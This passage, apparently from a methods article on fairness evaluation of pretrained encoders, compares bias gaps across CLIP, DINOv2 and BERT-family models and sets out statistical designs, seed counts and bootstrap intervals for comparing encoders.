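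Their suspicion could apply to a test with 60 occupations. Two encoders might be equally biased overall but show it on different occupations, so a short list would give them different scores. The variation between pretraining runs might be much smaller on Bias in Bios, which has 99,000 test biographies. Storing vectors from all 25 MultiBERTs for those biographies would settle whether it is.

### Frozen features from different encoders

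In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) compare three frozen encoders under the same training procedure, though with images. Two are versions of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and the third is DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The researchers trained a small network on the frozen features to detect high cheekbones in celebrity portraits. They then kept that network fixed and trained a linear head on its 256 outputs, rather than on the encoder's original features, to predict whether each person was young.

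The table gives percentages and percentage points, averaged over five seeds. The gaps are between women and men, and the equalized odds figures appear to be the sum of the two differences, not the larger one.

| Frozen encoder | Average precision | Demographic parity gap | TPR gap | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap with FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.5 | 21.4 | 4.9 | 23.6 | 9.1 |
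| CLIP ResNet-50 | 96.6 | 23.4 | 6.1 | 29.4 | 12.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 95.2 | 23.5 | 7.3 | 35.3 | 9.1 |

The encoders are close in average precision and demographic parity, but DINOv2's equalized odds gap is nearly 12 points larger than the first CLIP model's. This difference is about nine standard errors over the five seeds, so seed noise cannot explain it. The choice of frozen encoder can therefore matter, at least for this measure. The two CLIP models' equalized odds gaps differ by six points, but their average precision is almost the same, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

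FairSplit divides the 256 outputs into one part for prediction and another that collects information about gender, and penalises HSIC between the first part and gender. It reduced the demographic parity gap by 11 to 14 points, far more than the encoders differed from one another, and lowered average precision by 3 to 4 points. It also changed the order of the encoders, moving DINOv2 from the largest gap to a tie for the smallest. On frozen CLIP features, a linear probe predicted gender from the prediction part with only 50% to 64% accuracy, depending on the task, but a nonlinear probe reached 89% to 97%.

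In another experiment, Shkabrii and colleagues trained five image encoders along with their heads to predict whether a face is labelled attractive. Without a fairness method, all five demographic parity gaps fell between 50.6 and 53.2 points. The proportion of faces labelled attractive differs by 40 points between women and men, so the labels probably account for most of each gap. With FairSplit, which they tuned for one encoder and reused on the others, the gaps ranged from 18 to 31 points. A comparison of encoders can therefore give different results with and without a fairness method.

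Size does not seem to explain the differences between text encoders in the erasure studies on biographies. Before any erasure, frozen RoBERTa had a larger TPR gap than BERT, which is similar in size, while DeepSeek's model, more than 60 times the size of BERT, had almost the same gap as BERT.

Newer encoders allow a cleaner test of size. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the Ettin encoders in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion weights, on the same open data and with nearly the same recipe. The recipe follows ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. With full fine-tuning, the 68-million-weight Ettin encoder averaged 87.2 on GLUE, compared with 81.5 for DistilBERT, which is about the same size.

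In a frozen comparison across these sizes, a larger encoder would also give the head more weights, because the vectors grow from 256 numbers to 1,792. Reducing all the vectors to 256 dimensions would show whether any change in the gap depends on the size of the head. Weller and colleagues also released hundreds of checkpoints from training, but these come from one run per model, so they cannot replace independent pretraining runs.

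### A minimum design for comparing encoders

How many encoders and runs a study needs depends on its claim. Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about a particular released model from claims about the procedure that produced it. A developer choosing between two encoders to download only needs to know about those two models. A researcher who claims that distillation or a new pretraining method reduces gaps is making a claim about a procedure, and needs several pretraining runs of each procedure being compared.

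The figures below are approximate minimums for an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference at the 5% significance level. They are based on the run-to-run variation estimated above and do not allow for test-set error.

| Claim | Minimum number |
|---|---|
| One released encoder has a gap 0.05 smaller than another, fully fine-tuned on HateXplain | 15 seeds for each encoder |
| The same with a difference of 0.02 on Jigsaw | 11 seeds for each encoder |
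| One pretraining method lowers the coreference bias score by 0.2 | 6 pretraining runs of each method |
| The same with a difference of 0.1 | 20 pretraining runs of each method |
| Size or another property has a correlation of 0.7 with the gap | 14 encoders |
| The same with a correlation of 0.5 | 29 encoders |

For frozen encoders with a linear head, researchers should resample the training set instead of varying the seed. Twenty training sets would be a reasonable minimum, because they estimate the standard deviation to within about 16%, compared with 35% for five. Researchers should use the same 20 training sets and one fixed test set for every encoder, fit each head to convergence, tune its penalty on validation data, and report results for at least two pooling rules and two layers. A head with hidden units also needs several seeds on each training set.

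The test set needs about 700 toxic texts from the smallest group to estimate a true positive rate of 80% with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points. Estimating a false positive rate of 20% with the same precision takes about as many harmless texts from that group.

Testing both encoders on the same texts makes the comparison more precise. If they disagree on 10% of 234 toxic posts, the difference between their true positive rates has a standard error of at most 0.021. If each encoder were tested on a separate set of 234 toxic posts and both had a true positive rate of 80%, the standard error would be 0.037.

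The confidence interval has to include every source of variation that the claim covers. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, resamples pretraining runs and test examples with replacement, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. When both versions of a model start from the same pretraining run, the method keeps them paired. For a frozen linear head, the researcher can average over the resampled training sets within each pretraining run, or draw these sets at random as well.

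Leaving out one source of variation can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT on text with randomly swapped gender pronouns, either from the start or only in a short final stage. The bias correlation was 0.064 lower on average when the swapping began from the start. Resampling only the pretraining runs gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the difference was not statistically significant.

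Their proof covers measures that average a score over examples. An equalized odds gap is the larger of two absolute values, so intervals for it are unreliable when the true gaps are near zero. It is safer to calculate intervals for the signed differences in true and false positive rates and report both.

Storing the vectors keeps this design practical. Running all 25 MultiBERTs once over the 257,000 training biographies would take about 6.4 million forward passes, and storing the resulting vectors would take about 20 GB. The first section's example of full fine-tuning used about five times as many forward passes for only one pretrained encoder.
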